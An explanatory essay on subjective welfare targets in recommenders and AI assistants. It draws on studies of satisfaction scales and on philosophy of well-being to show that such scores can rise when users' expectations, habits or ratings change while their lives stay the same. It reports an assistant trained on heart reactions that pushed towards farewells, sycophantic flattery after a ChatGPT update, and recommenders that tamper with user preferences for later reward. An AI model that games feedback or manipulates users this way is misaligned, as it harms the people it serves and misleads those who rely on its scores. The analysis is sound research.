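# Subjective welfare targets and the incentive to change users rather than their lives

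## What is a subjective welfare target, and how can its score rise?

A subjective welfare target is a score, built from people's own responses, that someone trains or manages a system to raise. The responses may be satisfaction survey answers, approval ratings, or engagement, meaning observed use of a service such as clicks, watch time and return visits. An objective welfare target is instead based on goods that count as benefiting a person whatever her attitude to them, such as health, knowledge or friendship. Subjective targets are appealing because they let people judge their own welfare, and because software can collect responses from millions of people a day. Their weakness is that a system can raise the score by changing a person's wants, expectations or habits instead of her situation, since her responses depend on all of these.

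### What recommenders and assistants learn from

Recommender systems and AI assistants now work towards such targets on a very large scale. A recommender system chooses which items to show each user in a video feed, news app or online shop. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT replies to users' messages, and its makers adjust it partly according to how users react.

Recommenders first ranked items by clicks. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts that this favoured items with attention-grabbing titles, whether or not the content was any good. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, who would click on one video after another only to find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay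 up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewers never answer, so much of the score comes from a model trained on the answers, which predicts how everyone else would have rated the videos.

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those prompts, so it gets less than one answer per ten thousand views. Every session produces clicks and watch time, which easily outweigh the survey data in training.

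OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistants. It has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them on a set of reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did something similar at Meta with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. They trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward for another, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The team chose the heart partly because it correlated with return visits.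 Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The team calls the heart a practical proxy and does not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

This report uses three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The reward is the number the system receives after an action, here a click, a star rating or a heart. The policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. The horizon is how far ahead it counts reward, and a myopic system counts only the reward from the next step.

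Companies have good reasons to want a longer horizon. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a paper from Netflix, lists short-horizon objectives among the common pitfalls of evaluating recommenders, because chasing the immediate interaction can discourage exploration and hurt retention. After the April 2025 update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more prone to unwarranted agreement and flattery, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer horizon is hard to optimize for because, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out, return visits are sparse and delayed, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. A longer horizon also risks rewarding a system for changing its users. As Krueger, Maharaj and Leike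 (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, changing a user today benefits the system only through her later responses, so a truly myopic system gains nothing by it.

### A theory of well-being is not a target

Most philosophers who ask what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else, defend one of three kinds of theory. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them, usually including friendship, knowledge, achievement and happiness. These theorists would disagree about a woman whose husband is unfaithful but hides it so well that she never suspects. If her experience is as pleasant as it would have been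 with a faithful husband, a hedonist would say she is no worse off. A desire theorist would say she is worse off because she wanted a faithful husband and did not get one. An objective-list theorist could add that she lacks knowledge of her own life and a relationship worth having.

A welfare target is a measuring procedure, and it is subjective when its score moves with the person's attitudes and habits, whoever supplies the data. A theory of well-being does not settle which procedure to use. A hedonist may prefer hospital statistics to mood surveys if she thinks they track suffering more reliably. Someone who holds an objective-list theory may rely on surveys, since nobody knows better than Ana (an invented user who returns below) whether she has friends. Stray and colleagues note that existing measures of well-being combine reports of inner states ("I am tired"), reports of outward facts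 ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. A person's report that she went to work does not depend on her attitude to work, so it can serve an objective target even though she supplies it herself.

A subjective welfare target can be much cruder than the theory behind it. Li and colleagues base their questionnaire on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people directly about their experience is a good way to learn how they feel. But the ranking model receives only one tap on "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", from someone who has watched at least seven seconds of a video or half of it. YouTube concedes that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still does not want to recommend them. In that case it overrules a subjective score with a judgement about the quality of information,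 which is an objective standard.

### Six routes to a higher score

Krueger and colleagues start with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They add that any system trained on human feedback could likewise do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. But "changing its users" is a broad phrase, and it helps to distinguish five kinds of change from the way designers intend the score to rise.

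The score is meant to rise because the person's circumstances improve, and these include whatever the system itself provides. The tennis fan finally gets footage of the match, or someone with a tax question gets the right answer. The person stays much the same and responds better because her circumstances are better.

A system's choices can also change what a user wants, which researchers call an induced preference shift. If a feed serves mostly celebrity gossip, some users may come to want gossip, which is cheap to supply. Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate afterwards, and so presumably raises interest in such stories. Many induced shifts look harmless. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account describes how the site suggested an unfamiliar video-maker to his daughter, who became such a fan that the family took her to meet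 him. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" for a narrower case, in which a system influences users' preferences or opinions as a means to higher reward later.

People can also lower their expectations while still wanting the same thing. A tenant who would still love a quiet flat, but no longer expects one, may say she is content with a noisy one. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 qualitative health studies, reports that some patients recovering from stem-cell transplants called their quality of life good "considering what they'd been through". If the tenant eventually stops wanting quiet, philosophers would say she has an adaptive preference, meaning a preference that has adjusted to the available options, which are often poor.

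Habits matter mainly where the target is engagement. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, and they cite research in which many people reported watching more television than they approved of in retrospect. A stronger habit brings a user back more often even if she likes the service no better. A survey might show her satisfaction falling while the engagement score rises.

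Her score can also rise because she answers the question differently. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats the case of a person who rated chronic pain at 7 out of 10, went through the worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain at 5 because their scale had changed. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, compares a satisfaction scale to a ruler that can stretch or slide along the happiness it measures. He adds that changed expectations and changed reporting are hard to tell apart, since a single number reflects both. Health researchers use "response shift" for a change in a patient's internal standards, values, or understanding of the question, so the term covers several of the routes described here.

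The score can also rise without any change in the user or the scale she rates on. Han and colleagues found that their most heavily optimised assistant said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the ordinary version, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart on a friendly farewell, so training had pushed the model towards farewells, where people tend to press the button anyway.

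Finally, a system can lose the users who are hard to please. If five people rate a service 8 and five rate it 4, the average is 6. When the second five quit, the average becomes 8 and nobody is happier. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how this can happen without anyone intending it. In their model the expected number of users from group $k$ in the next round is

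$$\lambda_k\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the group's present number, $\nu(\mathcal{R}_k)$ is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's average loss $\mathcal{R}_k$ rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. One simulation began with two groups of 1,000 and a classifier that served both about equally well. Chance then left slightly less data from one group, the retrained model served that group slightly worse, and more of its members left. After 500 rounds nearly all the data came from the other group.

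A rise in the score does not reveal its cause. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey asking a random sample of viewing sessions how well a video matched the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta used the answers to rank videos in a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Better matching is the most likely explanation, and Meta reweights the answers to allow for people who ignore the survey. But reweighting cannot show whether some viewers' tastes moved towards what the feed offered.

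### Ana's score

A small example shows why a system might favour one route over another. Suppose an assistant's operator scores it on Ana's reported satisfaction, $S$, and that

$$S = 5 + c - e,$$

where $c$ stands for her circumstances and $e$ for her expectations. At the start $c = 4$ and $e = 6$, so $S = 3$. Improving her circumstances by one point, say by helping her find a better job, costs the system 10 units of effort. Lowering her expectations by one point, say by reminding her often how many people manage with less, costs 1 unit.

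| Action | Effort | $c$ | $e$ | $S$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Raise $c$ by 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Lower $e$ by 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both actions raise $S$ by 1, but lowering $e$ takes less effort, so a system that maximises $S$ with limited effort does that first. Raising Ana's score from 3 to 7 takes 4 units of effort if the system lowers her expectations and 40 if it improves her circumstances. If it lowers her expectations, she reports 7 but has the same job as before.

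The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how hard it is to change circumstances or expectations in this way, real reports follow expectations only to some degree, and whether Ana is worse off for expecting less is disputed. The formula does not in itself favour manipulation, because it gives a point of $c$ and a point of $e$ equal weight. If Ana's circumstances were easier to change than her expectations, the system would change her circumstances first. An operator who relies on $S$ is therefore assuming that people's expectations are harder to change than their circumstances.

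A target that rewarded better circumstances and none of the other five routes, if one exists, would make the bet unnecessary. In Ana's case, its score would have to rise when $c$ rises and stay the same when only $e$ falls.

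## How far do satisfaction reports follow expectations rather than circumstances?

In Ana's invented case, lowering her expectations by a point raised her score as much as improving her circumstances by a point. To test whether real people answer surveys in a similar way, economists look for events that change what people compare their lives with, without changing the lives themselves. The publication of salaries is close to such an event.

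### Learning what colleagues earn

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any California state employee, including University of California staff. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses about the site, and a few days later surveyed everyone about their jobs. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from about 20% to nearly 50%. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the new visitors looked up colleagues in their own department.

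The team built a satisfaction index from 1 to 4 using three questions, which asked how satisfied people were with their pay, how satisfied they were with their job, and whether they thought their pay was fair compared with their colleagues'. Among the 6,411 respondents with salary records, the email had no clear effect on the average score. But it lowered satisfaction among the lowest earners in each department, even though their pay had not changed.

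| Position in the department's pay ranking | Change in satisfaction index | Change in share "very likely" to look for a new job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | −0.15 | +8.0 percentage points |
| Second quarter | +0.02 | +0.8 percentage points |
| Upper half | +0.02 | −2.0 percentage points |

Only the changes in the lowest quarter differ reliably from zero. A drop of 0.15 is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and that average includes many people who received the email but never opened the site. Card and colleagues estimate that the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large.

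An email that mentions pay inequality might put people in a worse mood by itself. To check, the team sent other employees in Los Angeles a similar email about a list of top administrators' salaries, and found no such drop among lower earners. Still, only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and two of the index's three questions are about pay. On the question about overall job satisfaction, the effect on people earning less than the median is in the same direction but only borderline significant.

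Card and colleagues describe a worker's satisfaction roughly as

$$S = u(w) + v(w - m),$$

where $w$ is her own pay, $m$ is what she believes her colleagues earn, $u$ is what she gets from the money and $v$ is what she gets from the comparison. The email left $w$ alone and changed $m$. On a rival account, a low earner might take her colleagues' salaries as a sign of what she could earn later, and the news should have cheered her up. Reported satisfaction went the other way, though the team accepts that the information may still have been good for her on balance.

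The lowest earners had been the lowest earners all along and now knew it, so their lower scores shouldn't be taken as less accurate. The experiment shows that people can report higher satisfaction because they don't know how their pay compares. Card and colleagues conclude that employers have a strong incentive to keep pay secret, and they note that about a third of American companies forbade employees to discuss it. A manager whose bonus depended on job satisfaction would have the same incentive, especially as secrecy costs much less than a pay rise.

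Something similar happened across Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online and everyone could see everyone else's income. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Norwegians were not randomly assigned to see the records, so this result depends more on statistical assumptions than the Californian one does. But the surveys covered happiness and life satisfaction in general, so the result is harder to dismiss as a reaction to questions about pay.

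### What people get used to

If satisfaction reports followed only expectations, the effect of every gain or loss would wear off once people came to expect it. Psychologists call this idea the hedonic treadmill. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* traces it to a 1971 chapter by Brickman and Campbell, who compared emotions to the sense of smell, since people soon stop noticing a perfume. On this view, efforts to make people lastingly happier are bound to fail.

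Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can test this. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues followed Germans through twenty annual rounds. They could not reject the hypothesis that satisfaction returns fully to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. But people, especially men, showed little sign of getting used to unemployment. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) reports much the same from eighteen rounds of a British survey, with rapid and complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not to unemployment.

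Other researchers find less adaptation. The review *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* concludes that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability are all associated with lasting changes in well-being. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) summarizes the evidence on spinal injuries as showing some adaptation, but far from complete. Older accounts treated these injuries as the classic case of adaptation.

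The disagreement about divorce and widowhood may come partly from the choice of baseline. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, which also uses German data, found that satisfaction was already low for years before a divorce, a spouse's death or a job loss, and recovered only partly afterwards. Recovery therefore looks more complete when it is measured against the final year of a marriage that had been going badly for three years. Failing to reject complete adaptation also doesn't show that it happened, especially when people differ as widely as they do in this study, because average satisfaction can return to its old level even if many people's never does.

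Satisfaction reports do follow some circumstances for years, so the strong version of the treadmill is wrong. A system rewarded for satisfaction over several years would get little reward for changes that people soon take for granted, but it would keep being rewarded for getting someone back into work. These panel studies do not address how long deliberately lowered expectations stay low.

The reports also predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that a single number for how someone feels predicts better than a combined set of economic and social variables. The worse people said they felt, the more likely they were to leave their neighbourhood, partner or job, or to end up in hospital. This is good evidence that the numbers reflect feelings, but weaker evidence that they reflect circumstances, because a person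 whose expectations have risen may leave too. In California, the lowest earners became more likely to say they would look for another job, although their job had not changed.

### A change of feeling or a change of scale

A changed score may also reflect only a changed use of the scale. Fabian compares survey respondents to two teachers who agree about the quality of an essay but give it different grades, since one of them is stricter. He writes the process as

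$$r = \xi(l),$$

where $l$ is how satisfied the person actually is with her life, $r$ is the number she reports, and $\xi$ is her "reporting function", or grading style. Adaptation is a change in $l$: a man with a scarred arm stops being embarrassed by it and feels better. Scale norming is a change in $\xi$: the meaning of "8 out of 10" moves, and the feeling stays where it was. Sometimes a new standard also changes the feeling. People who practise gratitude during a lockdown compare themselves with the sick instead of with their former selves, and may really feel better for it. Fabian calls this a reference point shift.

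Health researchers use the term "response shift" for any of these. Fabian repeats the case of a man in chemotherapy who was asked how much his illness limited his hobbies. At first he answered "quite a bit", because gardening had become difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, had taken up reading, and answered "a little". He may have discovered that he loves books, in which case his life is better than it looks. Or he may have stopped counting gardening as a hobby he could have.

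New Zealand allocates visas to Tongans by lottery, and about 10% of applicants win. Stillman and colleagues, whose study Fabian describes, asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners had higher real incomes, yet they put themselves no higher than the losers did. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, however, the winners chose a position on average 0.75 steps below their present one. Apparently, they thought they had become richer but now judged their position by a higher standard.

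When Ana expects less, her satisfaction score can rise by the same amount whether she feels better or feels the same and grades more generously. Hedonists, at least, would count feeling better as a gain in welfare, but no theory of well-being counts more generous grading as one.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, give the clearest recent account of why two explanations of the Easterlin paradox are hard to separate. The paradox is that average life satisfaction has stayed flat in many countries through decades of economic growth, although richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at any given time. The treadmill explanation is that people became harder to satisfy, while the rescaling explanation is that they became more satisfied but also rated their satisfaction more strictly. Both predict the same flat average, and Prati and Senik say that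 no study has yet separated them definitively. They assume that rescaling occurs and work out how happiness would then have changed over time.

Prati and Senik's method relies on memory. Suppose a woman rates her life a 7 in both 2020 and 2025, but in 2025 remembers her life in 2020 as a 5. If her memory is accurate and she rates both years on her present scale, she has gained two points that the yearly ratings don't show. Prati and Senik apply a version of this method, with an allowance for memory errors, to American data from 1959 to 2008. They find that well-being rose substantially, roughly in line with national income, health and education.

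The correction can also reveal declines in well-being. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, and scores around the world barely changed in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown. Corrected for rescaling, well-being fell in both cases. Millions of people had left Ukraine by 2023, so the two Ukrainian averages may cover somewhat different populations. Even so, anyone using the uncorrected score as a target would have seen no sign that the war had made people worse off.

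People can misremember how satisfied they used to be. Fabian describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross in which students took a study-skills course that didn't improve their skills. They rated themselves 6 out of 10 both before and after it, but afterwards remembered having started at 4, presumably because they assumed the course must have helped. The Tongans may have made the same assumption about emigrating. Fabian tried to avoid this problem by asking 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a graph of their satisfaction over the past ten years, and also to say what number they would have given ten years ago. Both answers come from the same memories, so forgetting cannot easily explain a mismatch between them. He found widespread signs of scale norming.

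An earlier study by Prati and Senik suggests the opposite. Germans in the study saw nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time (flat, rising, rising and then falling, and so on) and chose the one that fitted their own life. According to a comment on the forum post *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, their choices remarkably closely matched the satisfaction they had reported year by year. The simplest explanation is that they remembered correctly and had kept the same scale, since otherwise errors of memory and changes of scale would have had to cancel out.

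Some researchers avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate the life of an invented character. If two groups rate the same character differently, the researchers treat the gap as a difference in how the groups use the scale and subtract it. Fabian reports that when one team did this for ten European countries, Denmark fell from first place in life satisfaction to fifth. A reader commenting on *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, another forum post, proposes Jane Eyre as the standard character because the novel never changes. But readers might change their minds about what makes a life like hers satisfying, and that would look like a change in how they use the scale.

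Harrison looks for signs of a stretched scale in the effects of life events. He used about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022 and studied five events: finding a partner, moving in together, separating, losing a spouse and losing a job. Their average effect on reported satisfaction shrank by about 35%. If losing a job hurts as much as it used to but now moves the score by 0.65 points instead of 1, each point must stand for about one and a half times as much happiness as before. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the events affect people as much as they used to. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each event is, because unemployment may carry less stigma where many people are out of work. But separation or job loss may have become easier to bear for other reasons.

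Estimates of the size of the problem vary widely. A meta-analysis of 19 health studies that Fabian cites found response shifts to be common but generally small. Harrison reads the memory studies as suggesting that about 10% of respondents rescale, yet he also calculates that German happiness could be up to 50% higher than reported. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed 100 people at length about how they arrive at their number. The interviews partly supported the usual assumptions, but many people did not use the scale in a way that makes their answers comparable with other people's or with their own earlier ones. Small errors of this kind may not matter much in a survey that nobody is trying to influence, but they matter more when someone gains from a higher score.

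### Happiness as an official target

Prati and Senik report that 85% of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework already include life satisfaction in it, and that British guidance encourages officials to weigh policies by their effect on life satisfaction. Some economists want to go much further. *Political economy of happiness* (2013) gives the example of Richard Layard, who wrote, "Happiness should become the goal of policy".

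The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have argued for years against making happiness a policy target. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, accept that researchers have made great progress in measuring happiness, but argue that governments should not therefore try to maximise it. In later work they complain that happiness research tends to imagine a "benevolent dictator", a government that uses the findings to do what is best. Real politicians want to stay in office, so once the public judges them by a happiness index, they gain from a higher index however they get it. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once an index becomes a policy goal, it can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness, because citizens will answer strategically and governments will manipulate it. *Happiness and public policies*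 (2022) treats government manipulation as the more important problem, and Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, repeats both objections.

This prediction is based on incentives, and it needs a plausible way to manipulate the scores. Fabian cites a finding by Deaton and Stone that people report lower life satisfaction just after answering questions about politics, so a government could raise its score by moving those questions to the end of the survey. The pay studies suggest that it could also influence citizens themselves by discouraging the comparisons that make them unhappy, for example with a salary secrecy law presented as a privacy measure.

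Part of the objection looks weak. One answer hardly moves a national average, so a citizen gains almost nothing by giving a false one, though she loses almost nothing either. Governments can also raise the score honestly, for example by reducing unemployment, which lowers satisfaction for years. Harrison cites a study by Helliwell and colleagues which found that income, social trust and the quality of government have similar effects on life satisfaction in different countries. Governments can manipulate unemployment and growth figures too, and the usual response is to have an independent statistical office produce the figures, not to stop collecting them. Such an office could keep the survey questions in a fixed order, but it could do little about a policy that changes what people expect.

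Kaiser and Oswald's results, and others like them that defenders also cite as proof that satisfaction scores are meaningful, come from surveys in which nobody stood to gain from the answers. Frey and Stutzer's argument is about what happens once somebody does. A measure that has been accurate for decades because nobody had a reason to distort it may then become less accurate.

Prati and Senik give statistical agencies instructions for adding questions about the past, which could help analysts correct for rescaling. But if the corrected index became a target, a government could raise it by persuading people that their lives used to be worse, because the index measures progress as the difference between how people rate their lives now and how they remember them.

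## Is a person better off when her wants are made easier to satisfy?

Suppose Ana has really changed and isn't just rating her life more generously. She has the same job, but she has stopped wanting a better one, feels better, and sincerely describes herself as content. Whether the system has done her any good depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

An objective-list theorist will see little improvement in Ana's life. She has gained some happiness, which is on most lists, but no knowledge, friendship or achievement. The way the system changed her may also be bad for her. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) mentions being deceived and being manipulated as things that such a theory might count as bad for people whatever they want. The case is harder for hedonists and desire theorists, because they hold that her welfare depends on her own feelings or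 wants, and the system has altered both.

### Contentment in bad conditions

For a hedonist, Ana is better off if she feels better and goes on feeling better. How she came to feel that way matters only through its effects on later feelings. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an experience machine. It stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and Nozick concluded that they care about really doing these things as well as about the experience. Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they fear a breakdown, feel that others need them, or are attached to the life they have. People who imagine that they are already in the machine are much more inclined to stay. These replies weaken Nozick's argument, but a hedonist must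 still accept that if lowering Ana's standards makes her feel as good as a better job would, and for as long, it benefits her just as much.

A hedonist can still distrust satisfaction scores, since someone may call herself satisfied with her life and spend most of the day tired and in pain. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985) presents a harder case, a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill but genuinely happy, because religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made him satisfied with his lot. Sen agrees that happiness is worth having, but argues that it can't be the only thing worth having, because that would imply this man is doing well.

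Sen thinks desire theories fail for a similar reason. People whom society treats badly lose the courage to want what others confidently want, so their desires become modest and are often fulfilled. His examples include the "hopeless destitute" and the "tamed housewife". He thinks they may still value what they lack, but they have lost hope of getting it, and wanting it would only bring disappointment. He sees nothing puzzling in a person who still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. If he is right, asking such people what they would value if they had nothing to fear could produce very different answers from asking how satisfied they are.

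The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes such people in *Women and Human Development*. She talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were far more discontented, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food. An official paid according to the villagers' satisfaction would have lost money by running the programme.

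Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women got less pay than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not complain, because she was sure nothing would change. A desire theorist can fairly object that this tells us little about what she wanted. She may have put up with the wage because it was the best on offer, and would gladly have taken a higher one. If so, she lowered her expectations but still wanted better pay, and it would be a mistake to infer her wants from her lack of complaint. The objection works less well for the villagers, who did not know they were missing anything.

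Feminists who criticise what women say they want are often accused of brainwashing them. Nussbaum replies partly by pointing out that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. Their approval is good evidence, since they have lived both ways. But it can't be enough on its own, because Ana has also lived both ways and would not go back either.

### The fox who decided the grapes were sour

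In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, made this the standard example of an adaptive preference. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants has to conclude that the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. Yet he thinks them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get.

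The fox could have adapted in other ways. He might have lost interest in the grapes while still believing they were sweet, or deliberately tried to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. One of the epigraphs to Elster's chapter is a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. In the fable, the fox deceives himself and nobody else gains from it. But a keeper who was paid a bonus for every contented fox, and had no way to get him the grapes, would have a reason to tell him they were sour.

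### Wants that somebody creates and then supplies

In Parfit's most famous case on this subject, he tells you that he is about to make your life go better, and injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. He gives you enough of the drug that you will never run short, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

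On what Parfit calls a Summative theory, fulfilled desires get positive numbers, frustrated desires get negative ones, stronger desires count for more, and the total measures how well your life is going. If the morning desire has a strength of 9, and every day you also wish, with a strength of 3, that you weren't addicted, then each day adds 9 − 3 = 6 to the total, or 2,190 in a year. The theory implies that the injection has done you a great deal of good, which he finds implausible.

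Parfit argues against repairing the theory by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. Someone in agony badly wants it to stop, and she would also rather not have that desire, since on his view a sensation she didn't mind would not be painful. If her desire didn't count, the theory would imply that her agony wasn't bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. For example, you would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer a cure. Satisfying the daily cravings doesn't count separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference.

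In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood doubts that Parfit's addiction case works. He points out that on Parfit's own account an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so an injection that fulfils such a strong desire could hardly fail to be pleasant. If it is pleasant and harmless, it resembles the morning coffee that a friend introduced you to and that you now crave and get every day. The word "addiction" suggests damage that the description of the case rules out. Heathwood compares your wish to be free of the drug to the discomfort of someone whose strict religious upbringing makes her dislike innocent pleasures. She would do best to lose the dislike, but the pleasures still benefit her. He also finds the idea of a global preference hard to make precise, since you can consider each morning's injection as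 a whole too.

The comparison with coffee depends on enjoyment, so it is weaker for habits that people keep up without much pleasure, such as watching more television than they later approve of. An engagement score treats such habits much as a Summative theory treats the injections. Every return visit adds to the total, even one made only out of habit.

Another weakness of the appeal to global preferences is that it relies on the addict's wish to be free, which a stronger drug might also remove.

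### Judging a life by the wants it produces

Parfit gives a milder example of preferences that depend on one's choice. He stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but if he had gone to a party instead, he would not have regretted that either. If not regretting an evening made it the better one, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. He therefore compares how strong the preferences would be. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, reading gives him the better evening. This rule is sensible for evenings, but it implies that the best treatment for Ana is whichever would leave her gladdest to have had it.

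Heathwood tests the rule with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. An eccentric billionaire offers you a life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, among people you don't want to know, in a career that doesn't interest you. You will never see your friends and family again. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing what you left, so that far more of your desires will be fulfilled than in your present life, which is decent but has its disappointments. Heathwood suspects that very few people would even consider the offer, and he wouldn't either. But he thinks the new life would be better for him, because he judges each life by the desires he would have while living it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, likewise judges a life only by your attitude to it while you live it.

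The main alternative is to judge every possible life by the desires you actually have. Heathwood objects that the answer would then depend on your choice, since the Brand-New Life would be better for you if you accepted it and worse if you declined it. He also objects that you couldn't benefit from trying an unfamiliar cuisine you would come to love if you now preferred your usual dinner. He concludes that refusing the billionaire may be reasonable even though it is not in your interest, and he leaves open what makes it reasonable. So on at least one carefully defended desire theory, completely replacing someone's wants can be good for her.

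But no desire theorist has to equate welfare with the amount of satisfaction. Sen distinguishes between treating satisfaction as the thing of value and using a person's preferences to rank other things, such as the goods she has. He shows with a two-period example that the methods can disagree. With the periods reversed, it describes someone who becomes easier to please. Let $G$ be a good job and $B$ a worse one, and let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be her satisfaction with each before and after the change:

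$$U_1(G) > U_1(B) > U_0(G) > U_0(B).$$

If she moves from the good job to the worse one as her standards fall, her satisfaction rises from $U_0(G)$ to $U_1(B)$. Yet she prefers the good job both before and after. A desire theorist who ranks the jobs by her preferences will say, without overruling her, that she has lost out. This works only while her ranking stays the same. Once she prefers the worse job, as the complacency pill would ensure, the theorist needs another reason to discount her new preference, and subjectivists have proposed several.

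### Informed wants

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts. Parfit quotes a version from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, on which a person's good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw, and could fully imagine, the consequences of everything he might do. This handles the cases of the fox who is wrong about the grapes and the villagers who didn't know they were malnourished. It also casts doubt on the satisfaction of the low-paid Californians before they learned what their colleagues earned.

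A system cannot get around the condition by hiding facts from Ana, because the standard is what she would want if she knew them. But it can change the tastes she would use to judge those facts. After taking the complacency pill, you could learn everything about the pill and your old life and still prefer your new life. The word "now" in Sidgwick's formula therefore matters, because Ana will probably refuse if someone explains beforehand what the system will do to her, but may well approve if she hears the same explanation afterwards.

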